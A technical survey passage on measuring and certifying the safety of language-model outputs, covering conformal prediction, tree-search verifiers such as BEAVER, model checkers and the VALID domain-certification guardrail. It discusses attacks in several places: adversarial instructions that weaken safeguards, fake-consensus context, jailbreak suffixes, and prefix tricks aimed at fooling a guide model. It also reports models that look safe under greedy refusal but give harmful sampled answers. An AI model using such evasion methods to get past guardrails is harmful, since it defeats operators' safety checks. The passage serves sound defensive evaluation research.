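A developer can avoid the factor (1 − α)ᵀ by treating each complete sequence as one calibration example. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot that uses a language model to choose its next action from a short list. A plan's score is the lowest score of any correct action in it, and the same threshold applies at every step. A plan passes exactly when all its actions pass, so a 90% guarantee for plans stays at 90% however many steps they have.

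Longer plans now lead to larger sets instead of a weaker guarantee. The lowest of 50 scores is usually much lower than a typical score, so the threshold has to fall, which admits more actions. If the steps were independent and alike, a threshold that 90% of 50-step plans pass would exclude the correct action at any one step with probability 0.0021, the same α as in the table above. Calibration takes less data because each plan needs to supply only one score. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples.

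In *COVER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep separate thresholds for each step but choose them together. Their method, CoVeR, groups tokens whose scores have similar distributions and gives each group its own threshold, so that a correct but unusual token isn't held to a standard set by common ones. An optimiser then makes the thresholds as strict as it can while a fraction of at least 1 − α of the calibration texts still pass all of them.

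Chen and colleagues describe the resulting coverage of 1 − α as independent of length, which is true only in the limit of a very large calibration set. For a finite set, the proved bound on the miss rate is α plus correction terms for every combination of step and group, and longer texts have more of these terms. With 50 steps, five equally common groups per step and 10,000 calibration examples, one of the corrections alone is about 0.7 at 95% confidence. The main paper has no experiments showing how the method performs in practice.

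Both approaches assume one correct sequence, which suits arithmetic better than letters or summaries. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) allows many acceptable answers. Its system samples complete answers, discards poor or repetitive ones, and stops when a confidence score reaches a calibrated level. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − α, and this guarantee doesn't depend on length. But it can't hold for every α. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that if no acceptable answer turns up within the sampling budget, no threshold can put one in the set, so each budget has a lowest achievable miss rate.

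### Coverage and harm

A coverage guarantee limits how often the set omits the correct text, but a safety requirement has to limit how often a harmful text appears. Suppose the right reply to a caller is "Please ask at the front desk". A set that contains this reply has the same coverage even if it also contains 46 replies that disclose Ann's extension. Adding a harmful text never lowers coverage, and the set of all possible texts has 100% coverage. If a program picks a text from the set at random, the guarantee alone therefore gives no useful limit on the probability of a leak.

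Coverage does bound the rate of leaks if every set holds a single text and the correct text is always harmless. With 90% coverage, at most 10% of answers are wrong, so at most 10% can leak. If a set holds more than one text, someone has to choose among them. Ren and colleagues have the robot ask a person whenever more than one action remains. They assume that the person picks the correct action if it is in the set, so the robot fails only when the set doesn't contain it.

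A system that acts alone on single-option sets and asks for help with the rest can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. If a fifth of all sets have one option and every miss falls among them, half of the decisions it makes alone are wrong.

The same averaging applies to inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that always covers group A and never covers group B has 90% coverage. A user who writes adversarial prompts can keep to inputs where the method fails. Such prompts are also rarely exchangeable with the calibration data.

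Even the same questions can stop being exchangeable if the operator changes a setting. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, ran eight small models on multiple-choice questions at temperature 0.5, with weights stored in 4 bits. Coverage was 90% when they calibrated under the same settings, but averaged 64%, and was 51% in the worst case, when they calibrated under other combinations of temperature and numerical precision. A low temperature reduces the probability of correct answers that the model does not rank first, so a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature can exclude them.

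An attacker can get a similar effect by adding text to the context. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026), open-weight models answered questions after reading an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could also target the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. An operator would have trouble noticing even a large drop, because a deployed system doesn't have the correct answers needed to measure coverage.

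## Verifiers that explore the tree of possible answers

For a single prompt, a verifier can compute exact next-token distributions along the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in a violation. This method doesn't need a per-token bound that holds in unexamined contexts. The violations found so far give a lower bound on V(prompt), the completion risk at the root, and counting every unexplored branch as a violation gives an upper bound. The gap between the two depends on how many branches the verifier explores, which ones it picks, and how long the answers are.

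### The most probable text first

BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, starts from the empty text, which has probability 1. It sorts texts into three groups: acceptable, violating and unresolved. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text. If that text is finished, the oracle labels it acceptable or violating. If it is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and BEAVER replaces the text in the unresolved group with its one-token extensions.

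The probabilities of the three groups always add up to 1, so

violating ≤ V(prompt) ≤ violating + unresolved.

The lower bound is the total probability of the violations found so far. The upper bound adds the probability of all unresolved texts, since any of them could turn out to be a violation. Both bounds hold after every step, so an operator can stop the verifier at any time and still have valid bounds.

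If violations are persistent, BEAVER can label an unfinished text as soon as the violation appears, which closes the whole branch below it. For the toy model with three-token answers, the search goes as follows:

| Forward pass | Text expanded | Its probability | Range for the risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1 | 0.010–1.000 |
| 2 | ask | 0.89 | 0.019–1.000 |
| 3 | ask ask | 0.792 | 0.027–0.216 |
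| 4 | dial | 0.10 | 0.087–0.216 |
| 5 | ask dial | 0.089 | 0.140–0.180 |
| 6 | dial ask | 0.03 | 0.141–0.151 |
| 7 | dial dial | 0.01 | 0.147 exactly |

The upper bound stays at 1 until the third pass, when the first answers finish without a leak. The lower bound jumps on the fourth pass because "dial 4417" has probability 0.06 and ends its branch. After seven passes, the verifier has covered every context that contains no leak, and the result matches the 0.147 from the recursion.

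Early labelling can make a large difference. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes shell commands but must not use certain ones, such as the command that deletes files. When the oracle labels only finished answers, BEAVER stops after eight passes and bounds the risk between 0.09 and 0.42. Labelling unfinished answers too reduces the number of passes by three and raises the lower bound to 0.17.

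With a real vocabulary, each expansion could add 150,000 texts. In the tests, BEAVER therefore keeps only the most probable next tokens, stopping when they cover 99% of the probability or number 500, and counts the discarded probability as unresolved. The range gets slightly wider but remains valid for the full distribution.

### Why this order needs the fewest passes

An operator can set a tolerance η and let BEAVER run until no unresolved text has a probability above η. This takes as many forward passes as there are unfinished texts with probability above η. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, for every η, no verifier that builds the tree from the root with one forward pass per expanded text can reach the tolerance in fewer passes.

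The proof uses the fact that extending a text never makes it more probable. If a text has probability above η, so does every beginning of that text. BEAVER expands texts in order of decreasing probability, so it expands all the texts above η before any others. Any other verifier must expand them too, because skipping one would leave an unresolved text above η.

The number of passes BEAVER needs is also bounded. The probabilities of different texts of the same length sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/η of these texts can each have a probability above η. For texts of at most T tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than T/η passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For η = 0.001 and T = 32, this bound is 32,000 passes.

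The theorem concerns the most probable unresolved text, whereas the width of the range is the total probability of all unresolved texts. At the end of the shell example, no unresolved text had a probability above 0.08, but their probabilities added up to 0.33. A different search order can therefore settle more prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues tried a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found, and proved 73 code prompts safe for one model instead of 54, using 30% more passes.

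### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model sees names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, and completes the address for another name. An answer violates the requirement if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the archive. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
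- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A set of pattern-matching rules checks up to 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a provocative sentence in up to 32 tokens, and a classifier scores the text after every token.

Each prompt also contained instructions designed to weaken the model's safeguards. A prompt is "risky" if BEAVER proves that the probability of an acceptable answer is below 0.9, "safe" if it proves that the probability is at least 0.9, and "open" if its bounds lie on either side of 0.9.

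The baseline is a sampling verifier that also produces valid bounds. It draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each new one to the acceptable or the violating total. Both methods could use at most 500 forward passes per prompt for privacy and 2,500 for the other tasks. The cells give the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts:

| Model | Privacy, BEAVER | Privacy, sampling | Code, BEAVER | Code, sampling | Toxicity, BEAVER | Toxicity, sampling |
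|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 153 / 146 / 1 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 85 / 32 / 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 142 settled, 158 open |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 145 / 150 / 5 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 95 / 31 / 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 163 / 84 / 53 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 80 / 13 / 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 32 / 0 / 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 157 / 119 / 24 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 95 / 29 / 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |
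| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 151 / 136 / 13 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 130 / 21 / 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |

On privacy, BEAVER and sampling reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling took about 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses. Their verdicts differed most on toxicity, where BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the passes. BEAVER can stop exploring a branch at its first toxic token, whereas each sampled answer accounts only for its own probability, which is tiny for most 32-token texts.

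Even BEAVER left between 120 and 161 of the 300 code prompts undecided. The threshold is also lenient, since a "safe" prompt may still produce a violation in one answer out of ten. To prove a risk below one in a million, a verifier would also have to reduce the unresolved probability below one in a million.

A prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 finished in under 25 minutes.

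### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

BEAVER's verdict covers one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown rate from a sample. If an event occurs in x of n independent trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which the probability of x or more events is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, the interval will contain it in at least 95% of samples.

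If the event occurs in none of n sampled answers, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With 12 answers, the upper limit is 26%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3.7 million answers, all without the event.

Wadhwa and colleagues apply this to prompts. They combine each request with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions, draw 300 prompts at random from the combinations, and count how many BEAVER proves risky. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the insecure code prompts are risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, at least 46% of the insecure code prompts are. The lower limits for toxicity are 14% and 26% for the two Qwen3 models and 83% to 90% for the other three models.

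The lower end of each interval is also a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky. The upper end limits only the share that BEAVER can prove risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, the interval runs from 29% to 40%. But BEAVER proved only 54 of the 300 prompts safe, from which the same method gives a lower limit of 14% on the share of all prompts that are safe. The true share of risky prompts could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

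This certificate covers whole answers of up to 16 or 32 tokens, but it describes an average over one constructed set of prompts, whereas a bound over a region of prompts covers the worst case in that region.

An operator can also apply Clopper–Pearson directly to sampled answers. A budget of 2,500 passes is enough for 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 39 of them are toxic, the interval runs from about 38% to 62%, far above the 10% threshold. Such a test would probably settle most of the toxicity prompts that the sampling verifier left undecided, since that verifier gives a verdict only when it is certain. For common harms, BEAVER's main advantage over an ordinary statistical test is that sampling error can't make its verdict wrong. Unlike BEAVER, the statistical test doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

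### Lower bounds for very rare harms

Sampling works badly when harm is rare, because the lower end of the interval stays at 0 until a harmful answer turns up. Nazeri and colleagues address this with a tree search that looks only for violations. The violations found in any part of the tree give a valid lower bound on the risk, however the search chose its branches. The search can therefore use a guess about where harm lies, since a bad guess only weakens the bound.

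Their guess comes from the network's internal activity. They run the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, average its internal vectors for each group, and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". Each unfinished text gets a score that rises with its probability and with how closely its own vectors point in this direction. The search expands the text with the highest score. When the oracle labels a text as harmful, the search adds the text's probability to the lower bound and closes the branch. Half of the budget goes to this search, and the other half to extending promising texts with their most probable next tokens.

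With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was always 0. For one dangerous request to Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 1, the tree search proved a risk of at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true risk, a model giving a billion answers a day would produce a harmful one about every 120 years on average. But the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the same budget was 26%, so the true risk could be much higher. The search proved a more useful lower bound for another request, to Llama 3.2 3B, where the risk in one setting was at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or an average of at least about 1,300 harmful answers per billion.

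Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this search and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, their version proved 6 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. It can't prove any prompt safe, because it has no upper bound. However, the test used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer harms.

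### Markov-chain model checkers

Other researchers first build a limited tree and then pass it to a model checker as a Markov chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, which works this way. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches α, with at most k tokens kept. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state.

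The approach relies on a few tokens having most of the probability. For Google's Gemma models, the three most probable tokens together had over 90% of the probability on average. A model checker can also check requirements about the order of events, such as a score that must stay above a limit throughout the text.

In one test, Gross and colleagues gave several models the words "The player won because" and measured the probability that the next five tokens would lean towards male terms. For Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the result was 0.0365. The chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took over 13 hours. But keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total. So 0.0365 is a lower limit on the model's actual probability, which, by this guarantee alone, could be as high as 0.71.

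The token limit k also affects the result. For two-token continuations from Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the measured probability from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states from 499 to 9,637. Replacing "player" with a near-synonym like "athlete" or "contestant" also changed the results noticeably, so a result for one prompt may not hold for a close rewording.

Spieker and colleagues include the discarded probability in their result. Their chain drops tokens with probability below 0.5% and texts with probability below 10⁻⁴, and stops after 20 tokens. As in BEAVER, their interval for the probability of an acceptable ending runs from the value computed from the chain to that value plus all the discarded probability.

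Even when trained on only 15% of the data, their manufacturing planner gets every test case right under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the chain proves only a 90.7% probability of a valid plan for that version, compared with 97.4% for the version trained on 70%. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the discarded probability from 2.5% to 1.9%. Lowering it further had almost no effect because the remaining discarded probability was spread over many very improbable texts.

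For most versions of the planning model, the chain contained no plans with steps in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues note that the discarded part could still contain such plans. For the 70% version, sampling could produce them with a probability of up to 2.6%.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* uses the same kind of bounded tree to study models that appear to refuse. A common safety test records one greedy answer to each harmful request. If the model refuses every time, its measured rate of harmful answers is 0%, even though sampling might still produce some. The paper's method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a tree of likely continuations, has another language model judge whether each one leads to a harmful answer, and adds up the probabilities of those that do.

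Four models refused all 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. Their harmful probabilities nevertheless differed by a factor of about 100:

| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Harmful probability in the tree | Highest harmful probability over 18 attack templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

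An operator who samples from Mistral-7B should therefore expect roughly one continuation in five to be harmful, by the judge's labels. The last column shows results for requests rewritten to try to get around the safeguards. The two Qwen models look almost as safe as Llama on the plain requests but are far more vulnerable to the rewritten ones, so again, a low risk for one prompt is little evidence of a low risk for others.

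To check the tree's results, the researchers sampled 100 answers for each of 540 request-template combinations and labelled them with a different classifier. Combinations with more probability on harmful answers in the tree also tended to have more sampled answers labelled harmful. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models. The tree is therefore a useful indicator of how often a model gives harmful answers, though far from an exact measurement.

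The trees are small. In the experiments that used the method to guide a search for attacks, each tree was eight tokens deep and split into at most two branches at each step, so it had at most 256 complete branches. If the two most probable tokens together have 90% of the probability at each step, such a tree covers only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of the total probability of the model's possible outputs.

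### Length returns as cost

If every step keeps at least a share α of the probability, a tree of depth T keeps at least αᵀ. The discarded share 1 − α plays the same role as ε in the product bound:

| Length T | Kept with α = 0.99 | Kept with α = 0.999 | α needed to keep 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 99.2% | 0.9987 |
| 32 | 72.5% | 96.8% | 0.9997 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 0.99999 |

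With α = 0.99, up to 27.5% of the probability can be unresolved after 32 tokens. If the cap of k tokens takes effect first, this bound no longer holds. In practice the loss can be much smaller, because many next tokens are nearly certain and some branches end early. BEAVER's 99% filter and its limit on the number of stored texts discarded only about 2% of the probability on the code and toxicity tasks.

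Most of BEAVER's unresolved probability comes from texts below the tolerance. For Qwen3-4B on code, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how the average range narrows as the tolerance gets stricter:

| Tolerance η | Average forward passes | Average width of the range | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance takes about five times as many passes and narrows the average range by less than 40%. If both trends continued, narrowing it to 0.01 would take on the order of 100 million passes per prompt.

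This problem arises even if a model chooses between two equally likely phrasings at only ten points in an answer and everything else is certain. Each of the 1,024 possible answers then has a probability just below 0.001. With η = 0.001, BEAVER stops before it labels any of them, and the upper bound on the risk is still 1. A 1,000-token letter contains far more than ten such choices.

Long answers are harder to prove safe than to prove risky. A verifier can stop exploring a branch as soon as a persistent violation appears, but it must reach the end of an acceptable text before counting it as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For one model, 301 sampled chains of reasoning on the toxicity task ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the resulting answer safe for only one of them, because the model could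 word its refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

BEAVER's guarantee also covers only the first 32 tokens of an answer, because it treats an answer that reaches that length as finished. A "safe" verdict therefore doesn't rule out a later violation. This matters little in the code task, where the insecure line usually comes first, but it matters a great deal for an essay.

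The reasoning experiment suggests one way to handle longer outputs: sampling the long part and verifying the short part. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and ran BEAVER on the answer after each one. The bounds on an answer are exact for the chain that precedes it, but any claim about all chains is statistical.

Searches also work better when the model concentrates its probability on a few texts. Cooper and colleagues use a beam search to find near-copies of 50-token passages from training data. In one case with a true probability of about 0.01, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using roughly as much compute as 20 samples. The method suits a memorised passage, because one wording and its close variants have most of the probability, but not a harmful idea that a model can express in thousands of ways.

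A per-token bound could help with the branches that the search never reaches, but it would have to be proved for contexts the search didn't examine. Suppose a quarter of the probability is unresolved, each unresolved text has at most 32 tokens to go, and someone has proved that the next token completes a violation with probability at most ε = 10⁻⁴ in every later context. By the union bound, these branches add at most 0.25 × 32 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.0008 to the risk, instead of 0.25.

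### Dependence on the judge

More computation narrows these ranges but can't correct errors in the oracle's labels. If a judge wrongly flags harmless answers with a combined probability of 0.002, even a perfect search will give a risk of at least 0.002. The total harmful probability measured for Llama-3.1-8B on the plain requests was also 0.002, so values this small may reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's behavior. If the judge misses harmful answers, the search underestimates the risk and can classify a dangerous prompt as safe.

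Simple oracles also misclassify texts. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms in several experiments, and such a list counts a refusal as harmful if it mentions a listed term. With a learned classifier, someone has to choose a threshold. In an earlier set of 318 toxicity prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the number that BEAVER proved risky for Gemma-3-12B from 251 to 242. The verdicts therefore changed little with the threshold, though a different classifier could still label different texts as toxic.

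Unfinished texts cause further errors. In the reasoning experiment, the pattern-matching rules often accepted code that a model drafted in its reasoning, but BEAVER then proved the final answer risky. This happened for 49% of the accepted drafts from one model and 22% from the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, and the final answer included it.

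## Domain certification: a bound that holds for every prompt

A tree search covers only one prompt, and an attacker can write another. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, then agrees once the user adds a string of odd characters to the same request. The paper's guardrail, VALID, has a proved bound that holds for every possible prompt. But the bound applies to one answer at a time, and adding it up over all the answers an operator wants to avoid can easily give a total that guarantees nothing.

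### A guide that never sees the prompt

VALID uses two language models. A strong model L writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G, trained only on texts in the permitted domain, scores them. G is not given the prompt, so G(y) is the probability that it would generate the text y unprompted.

For a prompt x, the system draws a complete answer y of T tokens from L and computes both probabilities. It serves the answer if

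L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kT) · G(y),

where the operator chooses k. If the answer fails this test, the system draws another, and after R failed tries it abstains.

The parameter k sets the limit per token. With k = 3, the strong model's probability for an answer can exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 2³ = 8 for each token. The limit applies to the whole answer, so one token can exceed a factor of 8 if others stay far enough below it. The system therefore has to finish an answer before testing it, and the user can't watch the text appear word by word.

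In an example from Emde and colleagues, the strong model gives every token probability 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in on-topic text and 0.01 in off-topic text. The ratio of the strong model's probability to the guide's therefore grows by a factor of 2 per token for on-topic text and 10 for off-topic text, so k = 3 separates the two at every length. A fixed limit of 100 on the total ratio would instead reject on-topic texts of seven or more tokens, because 2⁷ = 128, and accept an off-topic text of two tokens.

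### The proof

The certificate states that for every prompt x and every text y of T tokens,

P(the system serves y | x) ≤ 2^(kT) · R · G(y).

The bound holds for any prompt x and any text y. If y fails the test for x, the system never serves it, so its probability is 0. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kT) · G(y). Each try produces y with probability L(y | x), so by the union bound, the probability that any of the R tries produces y is at most R · 2^(kT) · G(y).

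The proof makes no assumption about the size or quality of either network. With a poor guide, the bound still holds but may be useless. The proof does require that L(y | x) in the test be the probability with which the system samples y, at the same temperature and top-k setting.

An attacker controls the prompt x, but x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". The strong model is very likely to write this sentence when a user asks it to repeat it, less likely when asked what a cow drinks, and even less likely when asked which animal drinks milk. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9, 0.01 and 10⁻⁷, and the limit for this sentence is one in a million. The system rejects the sentence after the first two prompts and accepts it after the third, where the strong model's probability of writing it is already below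 the limit.

A better jailbreak therefore helps the attacker only until L(y | x) reaches the limit. Above the limit, the probability of getting the text drops to zero. The best attack is a prompt that puts L(y | x) just below the limit, and the attacker has to find that prompt without seeing the guide's scores.

The attacker can influence the text that the guide scores by prompting the strong model to begin its answer with a particular string and then explain how to build a bomb. If the string happens to make the guide assign a higher probability to what follows, G(y) rises. The theorem still holds, because the answer with the string is a different text with its own, weaker bound. Emde and colleagues consider this attack unlikely to work, since the guide was never trained on instructions for building a bomb and the attacker learns only whether the system accepted the answer.

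### Length can tighten the bound

The product bound and the union bound both weaken with every token. VALID's bound can move in either direction. Let ḡ be the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities, so that G(y) = ḡᵀ. The bound is then

R · (2^k · ḡ)ᵀ = R · 2^(T · (k + log₂ ḡ)).

Each token adds k to the exponent through the allowance and also adds log₂ ḡ, which is negative, through the guide. If the sum is negative, the bound shrinks with length. With k = 3 and one try:

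| Guide's average token probability | Factor per token | Bound for 10 tokens | Bound for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.125 | 1 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1,024 (vacuous) | 10³⁰ (vacuous) |

When the sum is zero, the bound equals R at every length, which is vacuous. So a text gets a useful certificate only if the guide's average token probability is below 2^(−k), which here is one in eight. A weak bound on permitted text does no harm, because the operator wants the system to be able to write such text.

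Small numbers in this table can mislead because any particular long text is improbable. In the example, the strong model alone gives a ten-token unwanted text a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ after an ordinary prompt, and VALID's bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ is only about nine times lower. The bound matters mainly because it holds for every prompt. The strong model has no such limit, and a request to repeat the text could bring the text's probability close to 1.

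### From one text to all unwanted texts

An operator rarely cares about only one exact wording. Suppose that at each step 20 different tokens would continue an unwanted text, and the guide gives each of them probability 0.01. There are then 20ᵀ unwanted texts of length T, each with probability at most 0.08ᵀ, and these bounds add up to (20 × 0.08)ᵀ = 1.6ᵀ. For ten tokens, each text has a probability below about one in 90 billion, but the bounds add up to about 110. Because this total is above 1, it puts no useful limit on the probability that the system writes any of the unwanted texts.

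With ten unwanted continuations per step instead of 20, the total would be 0.8ᵀ, which is 0.11 for ten tokens and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100. The total shrinks as the text gets longer only if there are fewer than 12.5 unwanted continuations per step.

For unwanted texts of length T, the sum equals 2^(kT) · R times the total probability that the guide gives to those texts. In the example with 20 continuations, the guide gives unwanted tokens a combined probability of 0.2 per step, which is more than 2⁻³ = 0.125, so the sum grows with T.

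This total doesn't depend on the prompt, so a tree search like BEAVER, run on the guide alone, could in principle cover every prompt. But the allowance multiplies any probability the search hasn't accounted for by 2^(kT), which is about a billion for ten tokens and 10⁹⁰ for 100. To prove anything about ten-token answers, the search would have to account for all but a billionth of the guide's probability.

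Emde and colleagues write down the same sum but call it intractable, because the unwanted texts are too numerous to list and too hard to define precisely. They define two weaker certificates. An atomic certificate limits the probability of one particular text, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single limit ε that holds for each text in a set of unwanted texts. In practice, they use a finite test set and take ε to be the largest bound for any text in it.

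A domain certificate of 10⁻⁹ limits the probability of each listed text separately, not the overall probability that an answer is off topic. Emde and colleagues describe an operator who handles ten requests a second, can tolerate one answer from the unwanted set per year, and so needs ε to be about 10⁻⁹. At 315 million requests a year, that ε allows each listed text an average of about 0.3 appearances a year. With 1,000 texts on the list, the union bound allows 315 appearances in total. To keep that total at one, the operator would need ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the bound still wouldn't cover unlisted texts.

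For the listed texts alone, a blocklist would do better than VALID, because deleting those exact texts gives each of them probability 0 for every prompt. VALID's advantage is that it also bounds the probability of every other text, and anyone with the guide can compute that bound in one forward pass. The test set gives statistical evidence of how small these bounds tend to be for texts from the same source, but an attacker can aim for texts from elsewhere.

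The operator also has to decide what counts as unwanted. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could harm anyone. If a medical chatbot repeats "The sky is blue", that sentence is off topic but not worth guarding against. A love poem may be worth guarding against, because people could use the chatbot as a free poetry service at the operator's expense.

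### Tests in three domains

Emde and colleagues built a system for each of three domains:

| Permitted domain | Strong model | Guide's parameters | Unwanted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other prose |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109 million | The same, plus news on other topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

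They set k so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. In all three domains, 95% of the unwanted texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Because long texts are improbable anyway, they also compared each bound with the probability the strong model assigned to the same text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical domain, the bound was at least two million times lower for 99% of the unwanted texts and about 10²⁴ times lower for the median text. This comparison probably understates the benefit, since a hostile prompt could make the strong model much more likely to produce the same text.

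The domain certificate is harder to satisfy because the worst text in the test set determines it. For medical questions, enforcing a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every unwanted test text with a single try meant rejecting 15% of the permitted answers. Allowing five tries roughly halved the false rejections at most settings, while raising the bound only fivefold. Extra tries don't help at temperatures near zero because the strong model keeps producing the same answer.

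Emde and colleagues measured how much VALID reduces accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. They counted a question as correct if the strong model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference explanation. The score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

The guide was trained on PubMedQA's own training questions, which helps the score on that benchmark. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, the score was 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate is still vacuous, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. (These figures correct errors in an earlier version of the paper.) The guide assigns low probability to many MMLU answers, so VALID rejects them along with the unwanted texts.

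None of these tests measures the total probability of all unwanted texts. The medical threshold that best separated the test sets was k = 5.35, which rejected 99% of unwanted texts and 1% of permitted ones. This threshold allows a factor of about 41 per token. For the summed bound to shrink with length, the guide would have to assign all unwanted continuations a combined probability of less than about 2.5% per step on average.

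An operator could run only the guide and serve its answers, but those answers would be much worse. In a test on short sorting problems, a small model trained only on the permitted task completed 60–67% of the sequences correctly, compared with 91–93% for the general model.

### Better guides and harder tests

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tested VALID's medical guide on harder texts. To bring its domain certificate below 1, VALID had to reject more than half of the permitted medical answers when the unwanted texts were real chatbot conversations from a public collection, and about 30% when they were maths problems written as medical stories.

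They blame the guide, which learns language from scratch on a narrow set of texts and so relies on style and vocabulary. Their replacement, PRISM, starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Without further training, this model works very badly as a guide because it assigns high probability to text on every topic. They therefore train it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 others. One version, PRISM-GA, is trained to raise the probability of the medical answers and lower that of the rest. Another, PRISM-BC, is a classifier whose score replaces the guide's probability.

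Their results on PubMedQA, where the strong model alone scored 72.5%, differ sharply from the earlier ones:

| Guide | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues report it | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues report it | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

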